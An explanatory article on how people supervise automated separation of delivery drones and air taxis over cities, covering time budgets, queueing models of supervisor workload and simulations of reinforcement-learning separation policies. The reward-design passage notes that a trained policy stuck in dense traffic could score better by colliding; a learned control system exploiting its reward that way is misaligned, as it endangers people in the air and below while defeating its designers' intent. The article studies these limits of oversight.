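# Human oversight of AI-assisted separation in urban air traffic

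## How aircraft are kept apart over a city and who supervises the tools

Urban air traffic consists of aircraft making short, low flights over built-up areas. It includes small parcel drones and electric air taxis, which take off vertically and carry a few passengers between landing sites called vertiports. Both need separation assurance, which means keeping each aircraft at least a set distance or time from every other.

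In conventional aviation, air traffic controllers and pilots share the work of keeping aircraft apart. The controller watches a sector of sky on a screen and gives instructions by radio, and the pilot looks out of the window for other aircraft. This arrangement is hard to extend to thousands of small aircraft, many with nobody on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, and the space agency NASA have therefore developed concepts in which software does most of the separating while people on the ground supervise it. These concepts raise the questions of what those people can check in the time they have and what happens to the traffic when they can't.

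Delivery drones already serve paying customers in some places, while air taxis are in trials. The US Department of Transportation selected eight trial projects across 26 states in March 2026, according to the FAA. The trials officially started in July, according to BETA Technologies' *DOT’s 26-State Electric and Autonomous Aircraft Trials Officially Begin* (2026). Participating aircraft may carry cargo for revenue and deal with air traffic controllers before regulators have certified their type, which the trade outlet DroneXL (2026) calls a first in US aviation. The dense, software-separated traffic that the concepts describe does not exist yet, so most evidence about supervising it has to come from simulations or other kinds of flying.

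### From flight plan to landing

Planners divide separation into three layers, applied in order. Strategic deconfliction removes conflicts between flight plans before take-off. Tactical deconfliction changes an aircraft's speed, height or route in flight to prevent a predicted loss of separation. Collision avoidance is an urgent manoeuvre when separation has failed or is about to. The scheme comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization. *UAS Traffic Management Conflict Management Model*, by Johnson and Larrow, adapts it to small drones for a joint FAA and NASA research team. (UAS stands for uncrewed aircraft system, a drone together with its ground equipment.) Their model is a research document and has no regulatory force.

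Before a drone carries a parcel across town, its operator describes the route as a chain of blocks of airspace, each with a start time, an end time and a fallback location in case something breaks. According to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace, the FAA's concept requires operators who fly drones beyond their own line of sight to share these blocks with one another over a network. Uncrewed aircraft system (UAS) service suppliers connect operators to the network, and the whole arrangement is called UAS traffic management (UTM).

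The supplier adds margins for navigation error and similar uncertainties, then compares the plan with everyone else's. If two plans overlap, the operator can redraw the route or start an automated negotiation with the other company. It can also go ahead with the original plan, provided it has some means of tactical deconfliction and the supplier notifies everyone involved. A drone may therefore take off into a conflict that both operators already know about, so the strategic layer reduces the number of conflicts but does not eliminate them.

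The drone reports its position in real time during flight. If it strays from its declared airspace, the supplier's software changes its status to "non-conforming" and alerts the operator and others nearby. If the excursion is severe or prolonged, the status changes to "rogue" and the drone must abort its mission. Operators therefore have a reason to declare large blocks of airspace, although the strategic layer encourages small ones that fit between those of other operators.

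A conflict advisory service collects positions from the network, from radar and from aircraft that broadcast their own. It merges them into tracks, projects the tracks forward and ranks the aircraft that pose a threat, so that a person or an automated system can change course. If that fails, the drone has to avoid the collision itself. Johnson and Larrow assign this task to the aircraft because a service on the ground may be too slow or out of contact.

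The tactical layer is the least finished. Mehrnaz Sabet, who leads a NASA-funded drone-traffic project at Cornell University, calls it the "missing piece". She compares it to road traffic, where drivers sort out conflicts on the way instead of clearing their routes with every other driver before leaving home.

The FAA and NASA concept for air taxis is called urban air mobility, and it draws a good deal on UTM. In an overview of the concept, the FAA (2022) described aircraft flying along corridors between vertiports or airports. Any aircraft that uses or crosses a corridor needs a confirmed plan from a provider of services for urban air mobility (PSU), the air-taxi counterpart of the service supplier for drones. The FAA conceded that corridors would become restrictive if they existed in every class of airspace and full participation were compulsory. SkyGrid (2025), a company that hopes to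 become a PSU, plans to do so in stages and eventually to support operations without direct involvement from air traffic control.

*A Human-In-The-Loop Simulation for Urban Air Mobility in the Terminal Area*, by Suzuki, Tiwari and Dao, gives plausible numbers for a 15-minute air-taxi ride. The paper proposes an experiment with human participants and reports no results, but it specifies the traffic exactly. The taxis cruise at 60 to 90 metres per second and follow a single path to a single landing pad, at least 45 seconds apart. That spacing allows 80 landings an hour and puts roughly 3 to 4 kilometres between neighbouring taxis at cruising speed. Before departure, the provider checks the demand on the pad and assigns a landing time, which may mean holding the taxi on the ground.

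Wind and differences between vehicles then shift arrival times away from the plan, and Suzuki and colleagues recommend simulating errors of up to five minutes. Even a one-minute delay is longer than the gap between a taxi and the one behind it. Somebody at the vertiport must slow one aircraft down or speed another up, which is called tactical deconfliction. If two aircraft still come dangerously close, the crew or an onboard system manoeuvres to avoid a collision. Otherwise the taxi lands and the pad is free for the next one.

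The same flight illustrates three terms that are easily confused. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation between two aircraft, such as when the software projects that one taxi will be only 30 seconds behind another. If the gap does shrink to 30 seconds, that is a loss of separation, because the aircraft are closer than the minimum allowed. At cruising speed they would still be about two kilometres apart. A near mid-air collision is far more serious. The FAA defines it as an incident in which a collision was possible because aircraft came within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other, or in which a crew member reports that a collision hazard existed. Simulation studies usually use a fixed distance instead, since simulated crews file no reports. A tool that halves losses of separation does not necessarily halve near mid-air collisions, so it matters which of the two an experiment counted.

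### Why cities are hard

An air-taxi flight in the NASA simulations lasts 10 to 20 minutes, which leaves little time to notice that a plan has gone wrong and repair it. The options for repairing it may also be limited. A conventional controller can reroute an aircraft or refuse it entry to the airspace. Suzuki and colleagues allow the person in their experiment only speed changes, because conventional traffic, buildings and small batteries may rule out a detour. They describe this as the extreme case, and a real vertiport might well have a holding area.

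Buildings can obstruct signals as well as flight paths. A satellite navigation receiver needs a clear view of the sky. Between towers it can lose satellites or pick up signals reflected off walls, and the position it computes may be wrong by more than the width of a street. The same walls can block the radio link that a person on the ground uses to send commands, so an aircraft may be off course, or wrongly compute that it is, while nobody can correct it.

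Some aircraft that fly low over cities, such as police and ambulance helicopters, are outside the network. Many aircraft carry a transponder, which replies to radar signals, or ADS-B, a device that broadcasts the aircraft's satellite-derived position. Johnson and Larrow warn that crewed aircraft are likely to have neither in low-level airspace where the rules don't require them. Even where the rules do require them, some aircraft fly without them because they were built with no electrical system or because a controller has authorised an exception. When a service supplier declares a plan free of conflicts, it can rule out only conflicts with other participants in the network.

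A collision between two small drones poses little direct danger to people in the air, though it may endanger people below. As traffic grows, however, drones have to dodge each other more often, and Johnson and Larrow expect their paths to become less predictable for helicopters and air taxis passing through.

### The people who supervise

Here, a supervisor is anyone who watches separation software and may intervene. What supervisors can see and order varies greatly from job to job.

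Air traffic controllers have the widest authority but, in this setting, perhaps the least information. They can instruct any aircraft under their control to change height, heading or speed. Under UTM, however, the FAA does not track drones. It sets rules and airspace restrictions and can ask for data, while operators manage the flights. A controller may learn of a drone only when it strays towards an airport.

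A fleet manager oversees the routes and schedules of one company's aircraft from the ground. The manager sees that company's fleet in detail, but sees other companies' fleets only through the plans and positions they share. The manager can delay or reroute the company's own flights but has no power over a competitor's. Wisk is developing an air taxi with no pilot on board, and its *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2022) provides for a fleet operations centre with this role.

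A vertiport manager looks after landing pads and the traffic arriving at them. In Suzuki and colleagues' set-up, the manager has a map of incoming aircraft and a display comparing each one's estimated arrival with its scheduled slot. The manager asks crews by voice to speed up or slow down. Air taxis need no explicit permission to land, so they continue to arrive if the manager does nothing.

Remote supervisors of several aircraft have the most unusual job. The industry calls this m:N operation, where m people supervise a larger number N of aircraft. *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, by Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues, describes what one person supervising four cargo aircraft in Texas might face. One aircraft has just taken off from Fort Worth, another is approaching the Dallas area, and a third is taxiing at Waco. The fourth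 is joining the circuit at a small airfield with no control tower, among private pilots who navigate by eye. Each aircraft may use a different type of radio link. The supervisor must talk to a separate controller for each of the first three and listen to a shared frequency for the fourth. The paper also describes an alternative in which four people supervise the four aircraft. One handles the departure, one handles the aircraft at the uncontrolled airfield, and two share the other two aircraft.

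How many aircraft one person can supervise depends on what "supervise" means. In *Attentional Considerations in Advanced Air Mobility Operations*, Sato, Politowicz and colleagues distinguish controlling an aircraft, which one person can do for one vehicle, from managing it, where the person sets the route but cannot steer. They think one person could manage about 10 to 15 aircraft, though they acknowledge that this estimate comes from earlier laboratory tasks that only approximate the work. For larger numbers, they foresee the person acting as an assistant, who gives highly automated aircraft a goal, such as making 20 deliveries, and steps in when something fails.

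### How the work passes to software

To keep two aircraft apart, somebody has to gather information, assess whether there is a problem, plan a solution and carry it out. Sakakeeny and colleagues divide the work this way because software can take over each part separately.

The most limited tools only warn of a conflict, and the person works out what to do. Others recommend a single safe manoeuvre or a range of them, but nothing happens until the person gives the command. Suzuki and colleagues plan to compare both kinds of tool with no help at all. Their recommending tool is deliberately fallible. It may propose a speed that solves one conflict but creates another with a third aircraft, and they want participants to be encouraged to reject or change its advice.

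The software may also announce a manoeuvre and carry it out unless someone cancels it. This is a form of management by exception, in which the automation acts by itself and the human steps in only for flagged or abnormal cases. Finally, the software can carry out a manoeuvre and inform the person as it happens or afterwards. Johnson and Larrow include a version in which the pilot can no longer intervene.

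When a tool goes from recommending manoeuvres to carrying them out unless vetoed, the important change is in what happens if the supervisor does nothing. A distracted supervisor who misses a recommendation leaves the conflict unsolved, and the lapse shows up quickly. If the tool acts unless vetoed, the same lapse lets every manoeuvre through, including the bad ones, and it can stay hidden for as long as the software is right.

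How a supervisor can check a manoeuvre also depends on how the tool chose it. Engineers write the rules of a hand-written tool, for example that the following aircraft slows down if the predicted gap falls below 45 seconds. A supervisor can learn the rule and compare the advice with it. A learned policy is a rule for choosing manoeuvres that developers trained on data or simulated flights. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the manoeuvres score well, without producing a written reason for any of them. The two kinds of advice can look identical on the screen, but with a learned policy the supervisor can check the advice only against the traffic itself, which takes longer.

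Sakakeeny and colleagues use time as the criterion for who should hold the main authority to assess a conflict and choose the solution. The table shows their proposal.

| Situation | Conflict still far off | Conflict closer | Conflict imminent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One remote pilot per aircraft | Air traffic controller | Remote pilot | Aircraft |
| Several aircraft per remote pilot | Remote pilot | Ground-station software | Aircraft |
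| Radio link lost | Aircraft | Aircraft | Aircraft |

When one pilot handles several aircraft, the controller no longer has a role in separation, even at long range, because the controller can't rely on the pilot to respond to instructions in time. Software also takes over from the pilot earlier. Sakakeeny and colleagues reached these conclusions by reasoning about cargo aircraft. They ran no trial and did not specify how many seconds each column covers. Over a city, where flights last a quarter of an hour, the left-hand column would probably cover only a short time.

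### What researchers measure in a supervisor

Workload is the mental demand of a task. Researchers measure it through ratings, performance or physiological signs such as heart rate. Situational awareness means knowing what the traffic and the automation are doing and what they will do next. Sato and colleagues follow the usual division of situational awareness into perceiving, understanding and projecting forward. A person can do some of these without the others. For example, a vertiport manager may see two air taxis and know that one is late, but not foresee which aircraft it will crowd.

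Trust is a person's belief that the automation will do its job, while compliance and reliance are behaviors. A person complies by acting when the automation gives an alert, and relies on it by not acting when there is no alert. Someone who has stopped responding to alerts may still assume that all is well when there are none.

Suzuki and colleagues intend to measure workload, situational awareness and trust with questionnaires, because these interrupt the task less than pausing the simulation to quiz people. A weakness of this method is that a supervisor who has overlooked an aircraft does not know to give a lower rating for awareness.

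Older studies give reason to expect problems with human supervision. Sato and colleagues cite work from 1948 in which people watching for rare signals began to miss them within half an hour. They also cite a 1999 laboratory study by Mica Endsley and David Kaber. After the automation in that study failed, people recovered more slowly if it had been doing more of the work. Neither task involved air traffic over a city, and Sato and colleagues call for experiments in representative settings.

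Planners face an awkward choice about whether to require that people be able to take over when the software fails. If they do, the number of aircraft people can handle by hand may limit traffic, even if the software could separate more, as Suzuki and colleagues point out. Without that requirement, some people will be supervising manoeuvres they had no chance to stop. Sakakeeny and colleagues leave open whether the remote pilot should still be responsible for those manoeuvres.

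## Calculations of how much time and attention a supervisor has

Whether a supervisor has any chance to stop a bad manoeuvre is partly a matter of arithmetic. Take two aircraft flying straight at each other at constant speed. Once the software detects the conflict, the time left before they lose separation is

available time = (detection distance − minimum separation) ÷ closing speed

The closing speed is the rate at which the gap between two aircraft shrinks. Two air taxis that meet head-on at 75 metres per second each, the middle of the range Suzuki and colleagues recommend, close at 150 metres per second. If the software detects the conflict at 5 kilometres and the minimum separation is 500 metres, they reach the minimum after closing 4,500 metres, which takes 30 seconds. Two drones closing at 50 metres per second, with detection at 1 kilometre and a 60-metre minimum, reach it in about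 19 seconds.

These distances are illustrative, and the geometry of the encounter matters at least as much. A taxi catching up with another on the same route at 10 metres per second takes seven and a half minutes to close the same 4,500 metres. One-way corridors therefore give a supervisor far more time than a better display could. Time is short where routes cross or an aircraft strays into oncoming traffic, and shorter still if detection is late, for instance because a building blocks a signal. In the head-on case, each kilometre of lost detection distance takes away almost seven seconds.

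### What the time has to cover

Within those 30 seconds, somebody has to notice the conflict, understand it, decide what to do and send a command, and then the aircraft has to move far enough. The FAA's *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022) lists 12.5 seconds for a pilot in a cockpit, from seeing another aircraft until the pilot's own aircraft begins to move. Recognising the collision course takes five of those seconds, choosing which way to turn takes four, and the muscular reaction takes 0.4. These figures come from US naval aviation and describe a pilot looking out of the window with the controls in hand.

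*A Model of Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Detect and Avoid Maneuver Decisions* (Guendel, Kuffner and Maki, 2017) models a remote pilot's response to an alert as a series of random delays, fitted to simulator experiments with large uncrewed aircraft. On average, the pilot takes 5 seconds to notice the alert and form a plan, 11 seconds to agree the plan with an air traffic controller, and 3 seconds to enter and send the command, for a total of 19 seconds. The total falls to 8 seconds when the alert is urgent enough for the pilot to act before telling the controller.

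Nineteen seconds is within the 30, but the taxi has only started to turn by then. If it turns at 3 degrees per second, it must start within about 17 seconds of detection to pass the other taxi at a distance of 500 metres. If both taxis turn away from each other at the same moment, they have about 21 seconds. If we use the delays that Guendel and colleagues fitted and treat them as independent, more than half of the pilots who consult a controller would miss the 17-second deadline, as would about one in thirteen of those who don't.

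People can respond much faster if a tool tells them exactly what to do. *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) cites simulator trials of ACAS Xu, a system that helps uncrewed aircraft avoid other traffic. Pilots took an average of 17 seconds to respond when the system showed them which directions to avoid and they had to coordinate with a controller, but 2.8 seconds when it ordered a specific manoeuvre. The faster response is not better supervision, because someone who acts in under three seconds is obeying the tool and has hardly had time to check it.

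Neither model includes a step for supervising a learned policy, where the supervisor would have to judge a manoeuvre the software has already chosen and, if it is bad, find a better one.

Conventional airspace tolerates longer delays and more missing instructions than urban airspace. Bulusu, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Latency and Reliability on Separation Assurance with Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, simulated 100 flights merging towards an airport, up to half of them remotely piloted. They varied the delay between the controller's solution and the aircraft's response, and the share of instructions that never arrived. With delays of up to 30 seconds and fewer than 20% of instructions missing, no aircraft lost separation. With two-minute delays and half the instructions missing, 15 to 22 pairs of aircraft did.

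The 30-second tolerance doesn't apply to a city. Bulusu and colleagues used a minimum separation of 3 nautical miles (about 5.6 kilometres) near the airport, which is more than the detection distance in the air-taxi example. They also left out wind and navigation errors. Average delays in their study mostly fell as communication got worse, partly because aircraft that missed their instructions flew straight on, so punctuality can be a misleading measure of how well such a system works.

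### Why demand outgrows traffic

The calculations so far have covered only one pair of aircraft. N aircraft form N(N−1)/2 pairs, because each can meet N−1 others and N(N−1) counts every pair twice. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs and 40 form 780, so four times the traffic means about 17 times as many pairs.

A computer can easily check 780 pairs. The supervisor deals only with the conflicts it flags, but these can increase in proportion to the number of pairs. Suppose that each pair produces one conflict an hour and that each conflict takes 20 seconds of attention. Ten aircraft then create 15 minutes of work per hour, and twenty create 63 minutes, which is more than one person can do.

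Routes can change how the number of possible conflicts grows as taxis are added. When taxis fly in single file, only neighbours can close on each other, so 40 taxis have 39 pairs that could conflict, and the next taxi adds one more. Where routes cross or merge, some other pairs can conflict too.

Strategic deconfliction keeps flights apart in time, but if it removes a fixed share of aircraft pairs, the number left still grows with the square of the number of aircraft. Removing 95% leaves 39 pairs among 40 aircraft and 158 among 80. Late arrivals bring back some of the removed conflicts.

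### How long a task waits

A supervisor may also be busy with something else when a conflict appears. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an estimate of how long the conflict then has to wait. Tasks arrive at an average rate λ (lambda), and the person completes them at a rate μ (mu) while working, so an average task takes 1/μ. Utilisation is λ/μ, the share of time the person is busy. In the simplest model, the average wait before a task gets attention is

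mean wait = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

If a task takes 20 seconds, the mean wait is 20 seconds at 50% utilisation and three minutes at 90%. This 80% increase in tasks makes the wait nine times as long because a supervisor who is nearly always busy has little spare time to clear a backlog.

Saephan and Sadler, in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, applied this model to a remote pilot who handles the radio for 4 to 12 air taxis. The hypothetical taxis fly between San Jose and the San Francisco ferry terminal. A northbound flight needs seven calls to controllers, for example to request departure or permission to cross an airport's airspace.

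The model is called M/M/1. The two Ms mean that the gaps between tasks and the lengths of tasks vary randomly, each following an exponential distribution, and the 1 means that one person does the work. A single taxi calls at predictable points, but Saephan and Sadler argue that calls from several taxis at different stages of flight arrive more or less at random.

The call lengths came from an earlier NASA simulation in which 12 licensed pilots handled either 4 or 12 taxis. A call lasted about 14 seconds, including the controller's answer and the pilot's readback (repeating the instruction). Simulations of 1,000 half-hour sessions for each number of taxis, with random starting positions, provided the estimated call rates used in the formulas.

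| Air taxis | Calls per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait | Calls with no wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 28% | 6 s | 72% |
| 8 | 140 | 55% | 17 s | 45% |
| 12 | 209 | 80% | 56 s | 20% |

Tripling the number of taxis makes the wait almost ten times as long. In one sample session with 12 taxis, the pilot talked for eleven and a half minutes without a break. These figures cover only radio work, not the time needed to handle conflicts. If a conflict alert joined the back of the queue, the formulas imply a more than 50% chance that it would wait longer than 30 seconds with 12 taxis, compared with about 7% with four.

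Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research in which performance got worse below 40% utilisation or above 70%. By that standard, one pilot could handle the radio for 6 to 10 taxis, but they doubt that the limits apply to this kind of work. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, trace the 70% figure to an experiment in which people supervised missiles. They say "it depends" how many vehicles one person can handle.

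### Where people differ from the models

The waits in the table are sensitive to assumptions about call length and switching time. Real calls vary less in length than the exponential distribution implies, and correcting for this with the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula cuts the 12-taxi wait from 56 seconds to about 31. On the other hand, Saephan and Sadler allow no time for switching between calls, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If the pilot needs two seconds to reorient before each call, utilisation rises to 92%. With both corrections, the wait is about 90 seconds.

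Averages also don't show when calls cluster. In some simulated sessions with low utilisation, calls came in bursts, and the queues grew longer than in busier sessions with the same number of taxis. Conflict alerts are likely to cluster even more, because a gust of wind or a closed landing pad affects many aircraft at once. If six alerts arrive together and each takes 20 seconds, the last one waits 100 seconds, even if the rest of the hour is quiet.

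A sensible pilot would finish the current call and then handle a conflict alert before anything else in the queue. With 12 taxis, this reduces the alert's mean wait to about 11 seconds under the M/M/1 assumptions, which is still most of the 17 seconds before the taxi has to turn. It also requires the pilot to recognise which task is urgent. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) warn in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* that failing to do so in time can be catastrophic, and propose that software should help direct the operator's attention.

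Pilots also take shortcuts that the model leaves out. Saephan and Sadler excluded 42 of their 1,117 recorded calls because they didn't follow the standard pattern. In 26 of these the pilot skipped the readback, and in 12 the pilot combined several calls or aircraft. Both save time, so the real queue may be shorter than the calculated one. But the readback is there to catch misheard instructions, so skipping it is somewhat less safe.

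People also don't work at a constant rate. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) models an operator whose reactions slow down when utilisation is very low or very high. It proposes a rest of length τ log(u/u₀), where u is the person's recent utilisation, u₀ is the best level and τ sets how quickly utilisation falls during rest. If τ is ten minutes, utilisation takes two and a half minutes to fall from 90% to 70%. Air taxis keep flying during that time, so a colleague would have to take over.

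A supervisor's tasks grow at different rates as aircraft are added. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study of delivery-drone supervisors, treats monitoring workload as logarithmic, so each additional drone adds less work than the one before. It counts unexpected events, such as bad weather or an encounter with a crewed aircraft, separately. Radio calls grow in proportion to the number of aircraft, and conflicts can grow with the square of that number. A supervisor who can easily handle 20 aircraft on a quiet day may therefore be overwhelmed by the same 20 when plans start to fail.

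Perhaps the most serious omission is the delay before the person notices a task and it enters the queue. An older method, developed for robots in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, estimates capacity by comparing how long a robot stays active with how long a person must interact with it. By this method, one person could run eight robots that each need 15 seconds of attention every two minutes. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added the time that aircraft spend waiting for the operator, which reduced estimated capacity by up to 67%. The main cause was lost situational awareness, where the operator hadn't realised that an aircraft needed help. Even under management by exception, estimated capacity fell by 36%.

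These calculations are most useful for ruling out human intervention as a reliable safeguard. If even a quick response takes longer than the time available, training and better displays won't solve the problem. But a person who has enough time may still use it badly. In the ACAS Xu trials that Stroeve and colleagues cite, some aircraft came too close because a pilot spent too long coordinating with the controller, which a time budget could have predicted. Others came too close because a pilot chose a poor manoeuvre or turned back towards the planned route too soon.

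## Simulations of learned separation tools without a human

A time budget shows only whether a person could step in. To estimate how often separation software would need them to, researchers run it through many simulated flights with no human supervisor. Many of the tools they test are learned policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that score well.

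### How a learned policy chooses a manoeuvre

Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, simulate 20 delivery drones over Frisco, a suburb of Dallas. The drones share four routes, which merge at two points and cross at a third. (The policies are experimental, and are not the software that companies already use to separate drones around Dallas.)

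Every three seconds, each drone's policy receives the drone's speed, heading, acceleration and distance to the next waypoint. It also receives the speed, heading, acceleration and distance from the drone of each neighbour within sensing range that will reach the next merge or crossing before the drone does. It receives no data on weather, buildings or aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

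A neural network needs an input of fixed length, but the number of neighbours keeps changing. A technique called attention handles this by giving each neighbour a weight and combining them all into one fixed-length summary. Training sets the weights, so no engineer decides, for example, that the nearest drone matters most.

The output is a probability for each of three actions: speed up, hold speed or slow down. The drone cannot turn or climb to avoid a neighbour.

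What the policy learns depends on the reward, a score that it receives at every step. In Frisco, the main part of the reward depends on the distance d, in metres, to another drone:

- below 100 metres: −1
- from 100 to 500 metres: −0.1 × (500 − d) ÷ 400
- beyond 500 metres: 0

The simulator counts a separation below 100 metres as a near mid-air collision and removes both drones. A drone's reward falls by 0.0001 for each step of flying time and by another 0.0001 for any action other than holding speed. The drone gains 0.1 for reaching its destination and loses 1 if it runs out of time.

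A near-collision therefore carries the same penalty as 10,000 steps of flying time, or more than eight hours. But a drone that stays 300 metres from another loses 0.05 per step, so in a minute it loses as much as it would in a near-collision. A policy stuck in dense traffic could score better by colliding, since that ends the penalties. Chen, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing*, warn that this can happen when the training traffic is too dense, as can policies that keep every aircraft waiting in the air.

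Training starts with a network that has not yet learned which actions work. After each simulated run, the training algorithm compares each action's outcome with what the network had predicted for that situation. It makes better-than-predicted actions more likely and worse ones less likely. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one update, which keeps a few lucky runs from distorting the policy. The Frisco policies were trained on 2,500 runs of about 12 simulated minutes each, or 500 hours of traffic, in just over seven hours on one graphics card.

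All the drones in a company's fleet share one policy and learn from each other's experience. In flight, each drone applies the policy to its own numerical inputs. The way two drones get past each other emerges one speed change at a time, so no computer holds a plan that a supervisor could check.

Individual decisions aren't much easier to check. Twenty drones deciding every three seconds produce 400 decisions a minute. Guendel and colleagues modelled remote pilots who took 8 seconds on average to respond to an urgent alert, and a Frisco policy would choose again at least twice in that time. The effects of a decision are also slow to appear. One step changes the speed of the slower drone type by about 3 metres per second, so the drone takes more than half a minute to drop back 100 metres.

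### From airliners to air taxis

Some earlier work concerned airliners. In *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020) trained a policy to keep simulated Airbus A320s at least 3 nautical miles apart as they crossed a sector of airspace. The aircraft chose among the same three actions every 12 seconds. They tested the policy in 200 runs on each of three route layouts, with 30 aircraft per run. On two layouts, every aircraft got through without losing separation. On the third, an average of 29.99 out of 30 did, and the reported spread is consistent with one pair losing separation in one run. When aircraft changed speed at random, only 10 to 18 of the 30 got through.

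The policy did equally well with 100 aircraft per run, without retraining. However, the extra aircraft entered at the same intervals as before, so the traffic lasted longer but was no denser, which makes the result weaker evidence than it sounds.

Brittain and colleagues suspect that some arrangements of aircraft have no solution, and say they would alert a human controller to those. The network's four outputs are a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward, so it has no output for alerting a controller. Something else would have to identify the unsolvable cases, and the controller would then receive only conflicts that speed changes could not solve.

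Chen and colleagues applied the method to air taxis and found that it depends heavily on how many aircraft the planners allow into the air. They simulated three routes with two bottlenecks and held flights on the ground so that no more than a set number passed a bottleneck in any 200 seconds. The table shows estimated mid-air collisions per 100,000 flight hours. The target was at most 0.94, a figure proposed for private and other general aviation in the United States.

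| Flights allowed per 200 seconds | No tactical tool | Hand-written rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 75.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 122.1 | 115.3 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 112.7 | 242.2 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 145.4 | 370.5 | 23.9 |
| 11 | 155.5 | 673.2 | 32.4 |

The learned policy met the target with up to seven flights, and the rules with up to four. In heavier traffic, the rules were worse than no tool because aircraft slowed down for those in front until they reached their minimum speed and had no way left to avoid a collision. When Chen and colleagues removed the cap and demand was high, the learned policy's estimated collision rate was 196, hardly better than the 206 with no intervention.

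The collision figures are estimates because actual collisions are too rare to count. Chen and colleagues counted near-collisions, in which aircraft came within 150 metres of each other, and multiplied the count by two factors, each about 0.005. The first is the chance that a near-collision is an actual collision, and the second is the share of near-collisions that an onboard collision avoidance system would fail to prevent. The safety target therefore allows more than one near-collision for every three flight hours before the onboard system acts. A supervisor with ten air taxis in the air could see three or four emergency manoeuvres an hour even when the target is met.

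Chen and colleagues also made training more reliable by letting each aircraft respond only to those ahead of it. When two aircraft merge, one must speed up and the other slow down. It doesn't matter which does which, but if both make the same choice, the conflict remains. Under this convention, which the Frisco policies also follow, the aircraft behind gives way. A supervisor therefore knows which aircraft should slow down, but the one in front won't help if the one behind fails to do so.

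Later work has changed the policies' actions and goals. In *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), Murthy, Gao and colleagues trained a policy for air taxis over South Austin that changes height instead of speed. It chooses among five levels from 1,000 to 3,000 feet, and its reward combines separation with noise on the ground and energy use. Each extra 500 feet of height uses about 5% more energy over the trip. A supervisor who sees one of these taxis climb can't tell from the display whether it is avoiding another aircraft or reducing noise on the ground. The 2026 studies deal with complications such as rival companies, crowded corridors and unreliable navigation.

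### Failures a supervisor could see

Some failures are visible: the display shows two aircraft converging while there may still be time to act. Others are hidden because the display looks normal as they develop. A collision rate counts both, although a supervisor could respond only to the visible ones.

Sharifi and colleagues simulated two companies' drones flying over Frisco. They gave each company ten drones and its own private policy, then ran 300 tests per pairing. In some tests, company A flew faster drones with a longer sensing range, modelled on a Wing aircraft, while company B flew drones modelled on Amazon's. In others, both flew the faster type. Most near-collisions between the two companies' drones were of the visible kind.

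| Company A and company B | Near-collisions per run | Flight time, A | Flight time, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different drones: rules and rules | 0.77 | 5.88 min | 7.13 min |
| Different drones: learned and learned | 0.22 | 7.23 min | 8.94 min |
| Different drones: learned and rules | 0.006 | 6.58 min | 7.60 min |
| Same drones: rules and rules | 0.53 | 5.05 min | 5.05 min |
| Same drones: learned and learned | 0.30 | 7.42 min | 7.54 min |
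| Same drones: learned and rules | 0.14 | 5.46 min | 5.02 min |

In simulations by Sharifi and colleagues, a pair of learned policies had fewer near-collisions than a pair of rule-based ones. This comparison is fairer than the one by Chen and colleagues, because Sharifi and colleagues added features to the rules, such as responding to drones on merging routes. They thought the earlier rules made the rule-based approach look worse than it is. The learned pair still had 0.22 near-collisions per run of about 12 minutes, or roughly one per hour of traffic. Sharifi and colleagues call the learned pair more efficient because it earned a higher reward, but with identical drones its flights took almost 50% longer than those of the rule-based pair.

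The safest pairing was a learned policy with a set of rules. Perhaps a policy can learn to avoid aircraft that follow fixed rules more easily than aircraft whose policy is also learning. If so, a policy that had been safe could become less safe when a competitor updates its software, and the fleet manager relying on that policy would have no warning.

Two drones approaching the crossing at right angles, each at 30 metres per second, close at up to 42 metres per second. They go from 750 metres apart to 100 in about 15 seconds, and each policy makes five decisions in that time. A supervisor can see the drones converge, but encounters that end well may begin the same way, and the supervisor has no plan showing whether the next decision will solve the problem. Waiting to find out may leave it too late to step in, but stepping in early will interrupt many good manoeuvres.

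It would help to know where to look for the remaining near-collisions, but the paper is inconsistent. For drones of different types, its text places most of them at the merging points, while its results table places all of them at the crossing. The simulator removes drones after a near-collision, so the study also can't show whether one failure leads to another further along the route.

Bunching in corridors should be visible too. In *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors*, Aloor and Balakrishnan (2026) trained winged aircraft to organise themselves through corridors 600 metres wide without a central controller. These aircraft can turn as well as change speed, but they can't stop. They were trained three at a time and tested in groups of three, five and ten. Aircraft in the corridors were closer than the 300-metre minimum 1–2% of the time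 with three aircraft, 6–8% with five and 12–17% with ten.

The aircraft never collided and stayed inside the corridor at least 94% of the time. A supervisor would see an orderly stream with gaps that were too small. Restoring the gaps would be harder than noticing the problem, because ten aircraft in single file with 300-metre gaps take up 2.7 kilometres, and the single corridor in the tests was 1.6 kilometres long. Slowing an aircraft to restore the gap ahead of it may also close the gap behind it. Aloor and Balakrishnan assume that a tactical intervention follows whenever two aircraft get too close, but they don't simulate one. A person who had to make these interventions would be busy for up to a sixth of the time that aircraft spend in the corridors.

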